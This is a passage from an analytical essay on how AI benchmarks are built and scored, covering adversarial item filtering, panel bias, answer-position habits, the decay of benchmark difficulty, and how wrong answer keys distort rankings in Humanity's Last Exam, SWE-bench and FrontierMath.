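Humanity's Last Exam is more lenient with multiple-choice questions because a model may guess the right option. Guessing also affects the other rules. If the eight models on the MMLU-Pro panel guessed independently among four options, at least five would be right on only 2.7% of the questions. With 22 models and four options, as in ProactiveBench, at least six would be right on 48% of the items. Real models don't guess independently, but ProactiveBench's threshold is so close to chance that it probably removes many items that don't give away the answer.

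### What filtering does to a comparison

As with tasks that a collection method can't reach, the difference between two models on the full pool is a weighted average of their differences on the kept and removed items. If the filter removes a share W of the pool:

full difference = (1 − W) × difference on kept items + W × difference on removed items

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items. Model M answers 900 correctly and model N answers 800. The builder uses M as the adversary and keeps only the 100 items that M fails. N answers 40 of these correctly.

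| | All 1,000 items | 100 kept items | 900 removed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| N | 80% | 40% | 84.4% |
| M's lead in points | +10 | −40 | +15.6 |

Here W is 0.9, and 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 15.6 gives M's true lead of 10 points. N leads by 40 points on the filtered benchmark, even though it makes twice as many errors as M on the full pool.

This is the extreme case, where one of the models being compared is the only adversary. When neither model helped to choose the items, the lead can still reverse, but the size of the reversal is limited if the removed items are easy. If the benchmark's leader scores 99% on the removed items, the other model can lead by at most one point there. If those items make up 60% of the full set (W = 0.6), that can overturn a lead on the kept items only if the lead is smaller than 1.5 points.

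Panels reduce the effect of any one model but don't eliminate it. Li proves that a model never scores higher on the kept items by voting on the panel than it would if an outside model took its seat. On the MMLU-Pro panel, for example, one model's vote matters only when exactly four of the other seven answer a question correctly. A correct answer from that model then removes the question, while a wrong answer keeps it in the test and counts against the model.

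Testing models on a harder subset of tasks can widen the gap between them without changing their order. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has 642 software tasks, including 51 in a "Hard" split chosen based on model failures and expert audits. OpenAI's Astra solved 46 of the hard tasks and Google's Gemini solved 30, while the two tied on the other 591. Astra's 16-task lead is therefore 31.4 percentage points on the hard tasks but 2.5 points on the full benchmark.

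### The case for selecting hard items

Supporters of adversarial construction rely on three premises. The first is that easy items waste effort. They clearly waste money to run, since in the example above 8% of the tasks account for the whole difference between Astra and Gemini. But dropping items on which the models agree doesn't make a lead more statistically significant, as the rescoring of SWE-bench Verified showed. Filtering adds evidence only if the builder replaces the easy items with hard ones.

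The second premise is that filtering removes artifacts, so models can no longer score well without the intended ability. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* by planting an artificial cue in most of a simple dataset. Their filter, AFLite, removed most of the items with the cue, and a more flexible classifier could still solve the remaining items.

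They also trained RoBERTa on SNLI, a large set of language inference items, before and after filtering. They then tested both versions on pairs of sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The dog near the boy barked" contains the words "the boy barked" but doesn't imply that the boy barked. On pairs of this type, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% after filtering. On seven other diagnostic tests, accuracy changed by less than three points. AFLite therefore seems to remove some real artifacts, but SWAG shows that a filter removes only the cues its own classifiers can detect.

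The third premise is that filtering restores headroom, the room left for models to improve. Model accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after AFLite, while human performance stayed high. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo was about one point on MMLU and nine on MMLU-Pro, although MMLU-Pro's extra answer options and new questions also contributed. But a lower score doesn't always mean more headroom. HellaSwag's video questions were very hard for BERT after filtering, but people also got 40% of them wrong until the builders replaced the bad endings.

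### The case against, and the replies

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It isn't sufficient because a model can fail an item for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a wrong answer key.

In principle, benchmark builders don't need to use models to make items harder, because they can write better items, check the labels more carefully and use a larger test. But by the earlier calculation, reliably distinguishing a score of 98% from one of 98.1% takes about 126,000 ordinary items.

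They also object that filtering removes coverage of skills the adversary already has. If the adversary handles negation well, nearly all the items that test negation may disappear, and a new model that misreads "not" will lose almost no points. Kiela and colleagues, who discussed similar objections in the same year, recommend testing on all previous rounds and on good static test sets as well as the newest round. They compare this to software testing, where developers should keep old tests when they add new ones.

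That reply works only if the evaluation includes the static tests. The earlier rounds also consist of items that models got wrong, so they can't restore coverage of a skill that even the first adversary had. Kiela and colleagues accept the broader point, calling unnatural data "a real risk" and saying that builders would ideally combine adversarial items with others, preferably from natural sources.

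Bowman and Dahl also object that a model can outscore another by making different errors rather than fewer. The example of M and N illustrates this, and ANLI is a real case. BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, scored 91.3% and 92.6% on SNLI. On the ANLI items that writers had collected against BERT, they scored 0% and 47.6%. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's training data, so that the new model repeats fewer of the adversary's mistakes.

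Kiela and colleagues proposed using several adversaries with different architectures, and had begun a fourth round of language inference with two adversaries. This makes it harder for a model to benefit from differing from a single adversary. They conceded that the approach can't account for models that don't exist yet, and that a group of current models can reasonably stand in for future ones only if they are already fairly good. Phang and colleagues later found that rankings on filtered test sets could depend heavily on the choice of adversary.

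*ProactiveBench* gives two reasons why its results don't depend strictly on the panel of models used to filter items. The first is that the filter removes only items that reveal the answer too early, which can't measure whether a model asks for help. The second is that every future model will face the same items. The first reason is good if the filter really finds such items, but its low threshold makes that doubtful. The second doesn't answer the objection, because a fixed set of items can still favour some models over others.

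Kiela and colleagues also argue that the worst case matters more than the average for a system in a critical setting. That is a good reason to run an adversarial test, but its score doesn't measure performance on ordinary tasks. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, alongside regular testing on a conventional benchmark. Each system in such a competition faces its own attackers, so none gains because the attackers targeted a rival.

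Adversarial collection also costs more and makes results harder to compare over time. Kiela and colleagues report that each ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for a checked SNLI example, and argue that the expense could be worthwhile if the benchmark lasts longer. To compare models across rounds, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a service that runs the submitted models itself, so evaluators can test an old model on new items without asking its developers to run it.

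*SWE-Bench Pro V2* avoids much of the dispute by reporting results on the hard tasks beside those on the full set, so readers can see where the strongest systems differ and how much that difference matters overall. Each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one leading system, so even the hard ones are solvable. However, the hard split still doesn't separate the top four systems.

Builders who publish only the filtered items could make their results easier to interpret by naming the panel, stating the exact threshold and keeping each model's result on every item, as Li advises. If they also release the removed items, anyone can test two new models on both sets and check whether the filter has changed which one scores higher.

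## Is selecting against models fair, and does the difficulty last?

A benchmark that keeps only the items an adversary model fails will understate that model's ability, and often that of related models. The items usually become less difficult once much stronger models arrive. Three effects are easy to confuse but need different remedies: luck in the adversary model's recorded answers, bias against models that share its weaknesses, and loss of difficulty as models improve.

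### Luck in the recorded answers

Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of solving each of 1,000 items on any attempt. It tries every item once, and the builder keeps the 700 it fails. Its recorded score on those items is 0%. If it tries them again, it will solve about 210, or 30%, the same as on the full pool. The filter has removed 300 items without making the test harder.

Real items differ in difficulty, so a filter does remove some that are easy for the model. If p is the model's chance of solving an item and p̄ is its average over the pool, the expected score on a fresh attempt at the kept items is:

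fresh score = p̄ − Var(p) / (1 − p̄)

The filter has a larger effect when p varies more between items. The table shows three pools of 1,000 items, each with an average p of 30%.

| Chance of solving an item | Kept after one failure | Fresh score | Kept after three failures | Fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every item | 700 | 30% | 343 | 30% |
| 60% on half the items, 0% on the rest | 700 | 17% | 532 | 4% |
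| 100% on 300 items, 0% on 700 | 700 | 0% | 700 | 0% |

Requiring three failures helps a great deal in the middle row. In the top row, it only wastes items.

A benchmark paper therefore shouldn't report the adversary's recorded score as that model's launch score. If a developer reruns the same model a month later and gets 17% or 30%, the benchmark will seem to show rapid progress. An outside model of equal ability will also seem far ahead, because the items weren't selected for its failures.

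The launch scores of *Humanity's Last Exam* include some of this luck. Its organisers screened the questions with several leading models, yet GPT-4o still scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. They attribute the non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers, and chose to keep such questions rather than filter harder. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so guessing on those alone could yield up to 4.8%. GPT-4o scored less than that, so its score is not evidence that it can answer the questions.

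A model that always gives the same answers can still benefit from this kind of luck when its developer retrains it. Bartolo and colleagues retrained their three adversaries on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. On development questions where the original models had scored 0%, the new copy of BiDAF gave exactly the right answer 10.7% of the time, RoBERTa 15.7% and BERT 19.7%. A new model therefore has to score well above 20% on the BERT questions before its score is evidence that it does more than make BERT's errors on different questions.

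*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training experiment in which this reshuffling looked like progress. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on problems it had proposed, and after the first round its score rose on an exam selected using the original model's answers. The researchers then gave both versions a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, of which the original model answered 8.3% correctly. After one round of training, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the items the original had missed and fell by 37.1 points on those it had answered correctly. Overall accuracy rose by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An exam made up only of the missed items would have shown only the 3.8-point gain. Later rounds brought real progress, and the model answered 16.7% correctly after the third.

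The original model gave identical answers in both runs of the fresh exam, so running it again would not have exposed the problem. Results are often this stable when evaluators turn off random sampling. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated tool-calling tests at temperature zero on three model services and found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed outcome. Changing the prompt moved the results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompt.

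Evaluators can correct the adversary's score by discarding the answers used to select items and testing the adversary again. Repeating the same test is enough if the answers vary at random. If they hardly vary, the evaluator needs to reword the prompt or, where possible, test a retrained copy of the model. Retesting leaves the benchmark's items unchanged, so it can't remove any bias in them.

### What filtering did to 18 models

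Phang and colleagues ran the first experiment on that bias in 2021. They used four English datasets. MNLI and SNLI test language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA test commonsense reasoning with multiple-choice questions. They filtered each dataset with AFLite, which removes items that simple classifiers can predict from an adversary model's representation of the text. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on every filtered dataset.

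The copies that were tested had been trained separately from the copies used for filtering, and the results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs. Luck in one set of recorded answers therefore can't explain the results.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set. After it was filtered with the strongest adversary, the large version of DeBERTa v3, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Filtering removed less of the easy material from the two commonsense datasets, and most models stayed well above chance on them.

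The ranking of the models changed with the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled it. On the commonsense datasets, models that did well on the full set still tended to do better, but the exact order varied. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained base, the tested model never rose in the ranking and usually fell several places, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

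Filtering also left the test with a higher share of items that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the original builders required at least three to agree, so agreement can't be lower than 60%.

| Adversary | Adversary's accuracy on full MNLI | Agreement on kept MNLI items | Agreement on kept SNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| BERT, base version | 82.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
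| RoBERTa, large version | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3, large version | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Annotator agreement was about 90% on the items that AFLite removed in its first pass, whichever model was the adversary. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They point out that such items can be valuable if models have to predict how human opinion divides, but ordinary accuracy treats the majority label as correct.

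They also offer an innocent explanation for the unstable rankings. Once a strong adversary has removed the items it can answer easily, most models are close to guessing on the rest, and guessing ranks models in random order. This is plausible because all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the hardest sets. Models next to each other in the ranking were therefore about 0.6 points apart on average, while each score on a test of 1,000 items would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

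Models fell in the rankings when the filtering used their own base model. Random reordering would have moved some of them up, so this result is good evidence of bias. But it comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and from filtering with a single adversary, while benchmark builders now tend to use panels of much larger models.

### What a seat on the panel costs

Li measured the bias for panels. A member's vote matters only if it decides whether an item is kept, and the item is then kept if that member fails it and removed otherwise.

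Suppose a benchmark keeps 100 items, of which panel member M solves 30. If the builder replaces M on the panel with an outside model, the benchmark can lose only items that M failed and gain only items that M solved. If five leave and five enter, M solves 35 of the new 100. Being on the panel can't raise M's score, whatever the other members, the threshold or the items. The proof assumes that M is scored on the same answers that were used to select the items.

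The direction of the penalty follows from the logic, but its size does not. Li estimated the size from stored results on BigCodeBench's programming tasks, by drawing random panels of models and replacing their members. A member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. The penalty on this benchmark was roughly 35 points divided by the number of models. On MMLU it fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

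Four points is more than most leads at the top of a leaderboard, so using an eight-model panel can easily make one of its members rank below an equally good model outside it.

BigCodeBench gives every task in two prompt formats, one with detailed documentation and one with a short instruction. Li had panels of eight models vote using their answers to the detailed prompts, then scored the same models on their answers to the short ones. The penalty fell from 4.05 to 1.24 points. Across panel sizes, 31% to 34% of the penalty carried over to the other format. About two thirds of the penalty here therefore seems to depend on the particular answers used in the vote, and the rest on more stable weaknesses in the models.

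### Bias against relatives

Models outside the selection panel can also lose points if they resemble models on it. Li compared eight-model panels in which four members came from one line of models, such as Qwen, with panels of similar strength that had only one member from that line. On the items kept by the panels with four members from a line, that line's other models lost 0.66 points relative to similar models from other lines. The effect was detectable in six of the seven lines and below one point in all of them.

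Human writers can also find weaknesses that models share. The rotating copies of RoBERTa scored below chance on the later rounds of ANLI, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses common to such models rather than quirks of a single copy. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) adds that the models were usually confident in these errors. The average entropy of the RoBERTa models' predictions on second-round items was about 0.25, where complete uncertainty gives 1.58, so the errors were not merely bad luck on close calls.

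Such weaknesses can reverse the ranking of two models. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary inference data, RoBERTa led by 90.8% to 86.7% on MNLI. On ANLI's third round, collected against RoBERTa, BERT led by 28.8% to 22.1%. In reading comprehension, Bartolo and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa each did worse than the other on the questions written against it, even after both had trained on all the adversarial questions.

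MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark, can be used to test whether this happens. Four of the eight models used to filter its questions were from the Llama-2 family. Li identified 6,580 original MMLU questions that survived the filter and a later human review, and compared how models ranked on those questions with how they ranked on all of MMLU.

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Pairs that changed order | Expected from random subsets |
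|---|---|---|---|
| Five panel models and 70 unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| Those of the 75 that scored at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |

The first two rows support the innocent explanation that Phang and colleagues gave. The 31 weakest unrelated models scored between 24% and 27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%. Excluding these and other weak models removes most of the reordering. Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence slightly.

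The bottom row needs another explanation, because even random subsets that Li matched to the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and position of the right answer reordered only 34 to 44 of the 770 pairs. With descendants of all the panel's models included, 36 reversals were statistically reliable, and in every one the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2. The stored data don't distinguish the panel's choices from those of the human reviewers, so they don't prove that the panel caused this. However, a panel with half its models from one lineage would be expected to have this effect.

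Li found no reliable reversals in model order between BigCodeBench-Hard and the full benchmark. The number of model pairs that changed order was within the range for random subsets. But the hard set has only 148 tasks, too few to detect most reversals.

Larger and more varied panels are the obvious remedy. In Li's experiments, enlarging the panel reduced the penalty each member incurred from its own vote, but not the penalty from related models' votes. Drawing the panel from several model families did reduce the disadvantage for the family that had been concentrated in it, but nobody has yet shown that this makes the ranking more accurate.

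A stricter remedy is to choose items with one group of models and score only another. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) divided model publishers into two halves. They used the models from each half to find items that don't favour any model family after accounting for ability, then scored the other half's models on those items.

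The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapping places. But among pairs within one point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% swapped on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11.4% to 25.2% for random subsets of the same size and similar composition. No family gained consistently. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the chosen items reordered no more close pairs than random ones did.

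Zheng and Yang's results show that the choice of items can determine which model family scores higher when the scores are close, although they weren't testing an adversarial filter. Splitting the models into halves, as they did, also prevents a model from helping to select its own test. The split can't fully separate related models, because many publishers release modified versions of the same Llama or Qwen model, and these can end up in both halves. Builders can at least report results for panel members and their relatives separately, so that readers don't mistake the filter's effect for a difference in ability.

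### Filtering against one model and testing a stronger one

A filter can also miss weaknesses that only a stronger model can exploit. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Many have options that a well-informed reader can judge without seeing the question. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option changes "minor" to "various", which isn't the wording of the law.

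To remove such questions, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, eight times in random order, and rejected any item that it answered correctly at least five times. The filter kept 8,128 items. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on them, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5%.

Some models can score above 25% simply because they favor one answer position and the correct answer is often there. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its position preference alone.

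| Model | Score from options alone | Score expected from position habits | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter model) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time, which explains almost all of its score. Thirteen other outside models also scored within about three points of what their preference for certain answer positions alone would produce. The four with larger differences evidently used something in the options that Haiku had missed.

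Chance variation in Haiku's recorded answers doesn't explain the gap. When Ovcharov ran Haiku again through a different service, about 5% of its answers changed, but it still scored only 20.6%. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the stronger models' success either, although the questions had been public since July 2024. When asked to supply a missing wrong option, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% and 6.4% of cases, respectively. When given only the options, they did no better on those items than on the others.

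The filter had found a real defect. Eleven of the first 12 outside models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on the rejected items without seeing the question. But it missed too many of the defective items, because recognising those took more legal knowledge than Haiku had. SWAG had the same problem when its simple classifiers missed cues that BERT could use.

Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will pass the filter. That should catch more defects, but no panel can include stronger future models. His evidence comes from one set of questions and one filter model, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

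Rewriting the wrong options also failed to remove clues to the answer. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's score from the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below the 25% expected from guessing means the options still contain clues, since a model could learn to avoid the ones that look right.

Changing the format worked better. LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, has four-option questions whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". The options alone therefore contain nothing for even a strong model to recognise, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% when shown only the options. Where a subject doesn't suit this format, benchmark builders can report the options-only score beside the ordinary one.

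### How long the difficulty lasts

Even a filtered benchmark without giveaway options becomes easier as models improve. In one study by Bartolo and colleagues, BiDAF had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 5.5% on the test questions written to fool it. RoBERTa, after training on all the datasets combined, reached 74.1%, close to the human score of 78.5%.

Humanity's Last Exam stayed difficult for longer. At launch in early 2025, the best reported model scored 13.4%, and the organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on the exam's physics questions with access to tools. The model scored 47.3% with the original questions and grading, and 78.7% after experts excluded or corrected the faulty questions. These figures cover one subject and allow tools,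 so they aren't directly comparable with the launch scores, but most of the exam's difficulty has gone.

*ZeroBench*, a test of reasoning about images, has held up better. Its builders selected questions until the best models scored 0%, both on a single attempt and when a question counted only if the model solved it on all five attempts. A year later, the best score on the five-out-of-five measure was 6%. Models had solved up to 19% of the questions at least once in five attempts, but that measure didn't necessarily start at zero, so the 19% is weaker evidence of progress.

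A rising score isn't a fault if models have gained the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Testing models on the Ukrainian items with and without the question checks part of this. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered items when it could see the question, so it probably knows the law very well. But it scored 51.5% without the question, so the higher score is weak evidence that it can apply the law to a specific problem.

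Selecting items with the strongest available models keeps a benchmark difficult for longer but can make its results less reliable. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, the strongest adversaries left the items on which people agreed least, and models scored so close to chance that their ranking meant little. A builder who wants a longer-lasting benchmark therefore needs new, clearly answerable hard items as well as a stronger filter.

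## What do wrong answer keys do as models improve?

A wrong answer key turns a correct answer into a recorded mistake. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, they have little effect on models that score about 60%, because those models make far more real mistakes than the keys add. For models that score about 95%, wrong keys can cause most of the recorded mistakes and determine which model ranks first.

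*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) distinguishes between wrong labelled answers, faulty scoring and ambiguous questions. All three can lower a model's score in a similar way, by denying it credit for a defensible answer.

### From 60% to 95%

Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and its answers match a share m of the wrong keys. Its score is:

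score = (1 − e)a + em

With 5% wrong keys and a model that never matches one, this gives:

| Correct on sound items | Score | Share of recorded mistakes due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model can score above 95% only by matching some of them. It might make the same mistake as the person who wrote the item or have memorized the published answer. Suppose model A is right on 99% of the correctly keyed items and matches 5% of the wrong keys, while model B is right on 97% and matches 60%. B scores 95.2% and A scores 94.3%, although B makes three times as many mistakes on the correctly keyed items.

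If the two models were right on 65% and 55% of the sound items instead, with the same match rates, A would lead by 62.0% to 55.3%. In both cases B gains 2.75 points on A by matching more wrong keys, which is enough to outweigh a small real difference but not a large one.

Researchers had begun cleaning popular benchmarks before scores got this high. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators labelled the errors in a subset of MMLU by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where they could. Models of the time had difficulty correcting the errors, even when the annotators had identified the type of error in each question.

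Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised items from fifteen benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions with as few wrong or ambiguous items as possible. They worried that real failures go unnoticed if everyone assumes that models' last few mistakes are due to bad answer keys. On the cleaned items, the leading models of early 2025 still got some elementary arithmetic word problems wrong. The cleaning was incomplete, as *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports another 16 invalid questions in two of the benchmarks.

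### Filters collect wrong keys

Selecting items because a model fails them makes the problem much worse. Take a pool of 10,000 items with 500 wrong keys, from which the builder keeps only the items where a model disagrees with the key. A model that is right on 90% of the 9,500 sound items fails 950 of them and also disagrees with all 500 wrong keys. Of the 1,450 items kept, 34% therefore have wrong keys. A model that is right on 98% fails only 190 sound items, and the share rises to 72%. The general formula is:

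share of kept items with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The 72% share assumes that nobody checks the keys before filtering and that the stronger model never matches a wrong one. If the model matched half of the wrong keys, the share would be 57%. If it matched none but 10% of the original keys were wrong, which is plausible for very hard questions, the share would be 85%.

Expert review after filtering helps, but it has to be extremely accurate. The last column below assumes reviewers catch 80% of the wrong keys and never reject a sound item.

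| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong share before review | Wrong share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,800 | 500 | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | 34% | 10% |
| 98% | 190 | 500 | 72% | 34% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% | 51% |

To bring the share of wrong keys back down to the original 5%, reviewers must catch a percentage of them equal to the model's accuracy on sound items. They must catch 90% of wrong keys if the model is 90% accurate and 98% if it is 98% accurate, so reviewers who catch enough for one generation of models may not catch enough for the next.

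Wrong keys also make a filtered benchmark look harder than it is. Without review, a perfect model could score only 28% on the items that the 98% model failed, and a reader might mistake the remaining 72 points for room to improve.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* used a filter of this kind. If 5% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model matched them, about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers would have had wrong keys. The 5% is illustrative, and some attempts may have been new versions of the same question, but the reviewers clearly had a hard job. They didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

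FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, then reviewed the biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

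The builders replied with their own estimate, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert makes an answer disputed, the figure is 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how many experts have to object. The builders also announced a version they would keep revising, and Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, offered bounties for reports of serious errors.

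*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Alibaba and its Qwen model team, is the largest revision of Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 2,500 questions, it passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The score gains suggest that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a change to the question or the answer key.

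| Model | Original, all questions | Corrected, all questions | Original, revised questions | Corrected, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These older models scored between 20% and 40% on the original exam, and correcting it hardly changed their ranking, as the formula predicts. But on the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from behind Gemini and Claude to ahead of them, and DeepSeek's deficit to Gemini shrank from 11 points to 1.5. If all the questions had been as faulty as these, the original scores would have been a poor guide to which model was better.

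Physics is one of the worst-affected subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 questions that the researchers examined closely. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists checked the 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and traced 86 of the failures to the question or its key. Those 86 questions are 43% of the 202 physics questions in the study but 88% of the model's consistent failures. A filter concentrates errors in the same way. The physicists also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, so their figures should be higher than 16 in 99.

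### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks use software tests as answer keys, and errors in these tests can be harder to spot than errors in a printed answer. SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned version of SWE-bench. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, then selected 500.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

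- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
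- The other 7 had a mixture of problems.

If none of the 82 faulty tasks is solvable, the highest valid score is 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which would be 14 tasks below that limit. But a model can pass some of the faulty tasks by guessing or remembering the hidden requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of contamination. The audit also provides little information about the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved, where the more likely fault is a test that accepts bad code.

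OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated check flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which AI agents and engineers then reviewed separately. The agent review, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classed 249 that way. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

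By then the best score had reached 80.3%. To score that high, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Wrong keys can therefore inflate scores as well as lower them, and the two effects may partly cancel out in the total while still distorting the ranking.

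### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Benchmark builders can badly underestimate the error rate on very hard items, as happened with FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, so checking one is slow. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, the figure was 42%.

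Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. On the old version, a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored only about 58% unless it matched some of the faulty keys. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

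The same thing happened on a smaller scale in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day. They kept problems that AI could already solve because they wanted a representative set rather than an adversarial one. They converted symbolic answers to numbers so a grader wouldn't have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

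GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have made several mistakes. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one every time. Its final score was 49 out of 50 with web access, against 46 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each wrong key can shift a score by two percentage points, so a few uncorrected keys could have erased the three-problem lead.

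No model solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. This failure is also partly due to wording, because the intended solution relies on interpreting the question's terms loosely.

If Chandra and colleagues had kept only the problems that Astra seemed to fail, their benchmark would have consisted of contributors' errors and one rather loosely worded puzzle, and they would have reported a very low score.

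### When there is no single right answer

Sometimes a key is wrong because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Experts may follow different conventions, interpret the evidence differently or use a word in slightly different ways, as in Bowman and Dahl's example of whether a burrito is a sandwich. More careful checking won't produce a correct key for these questions.

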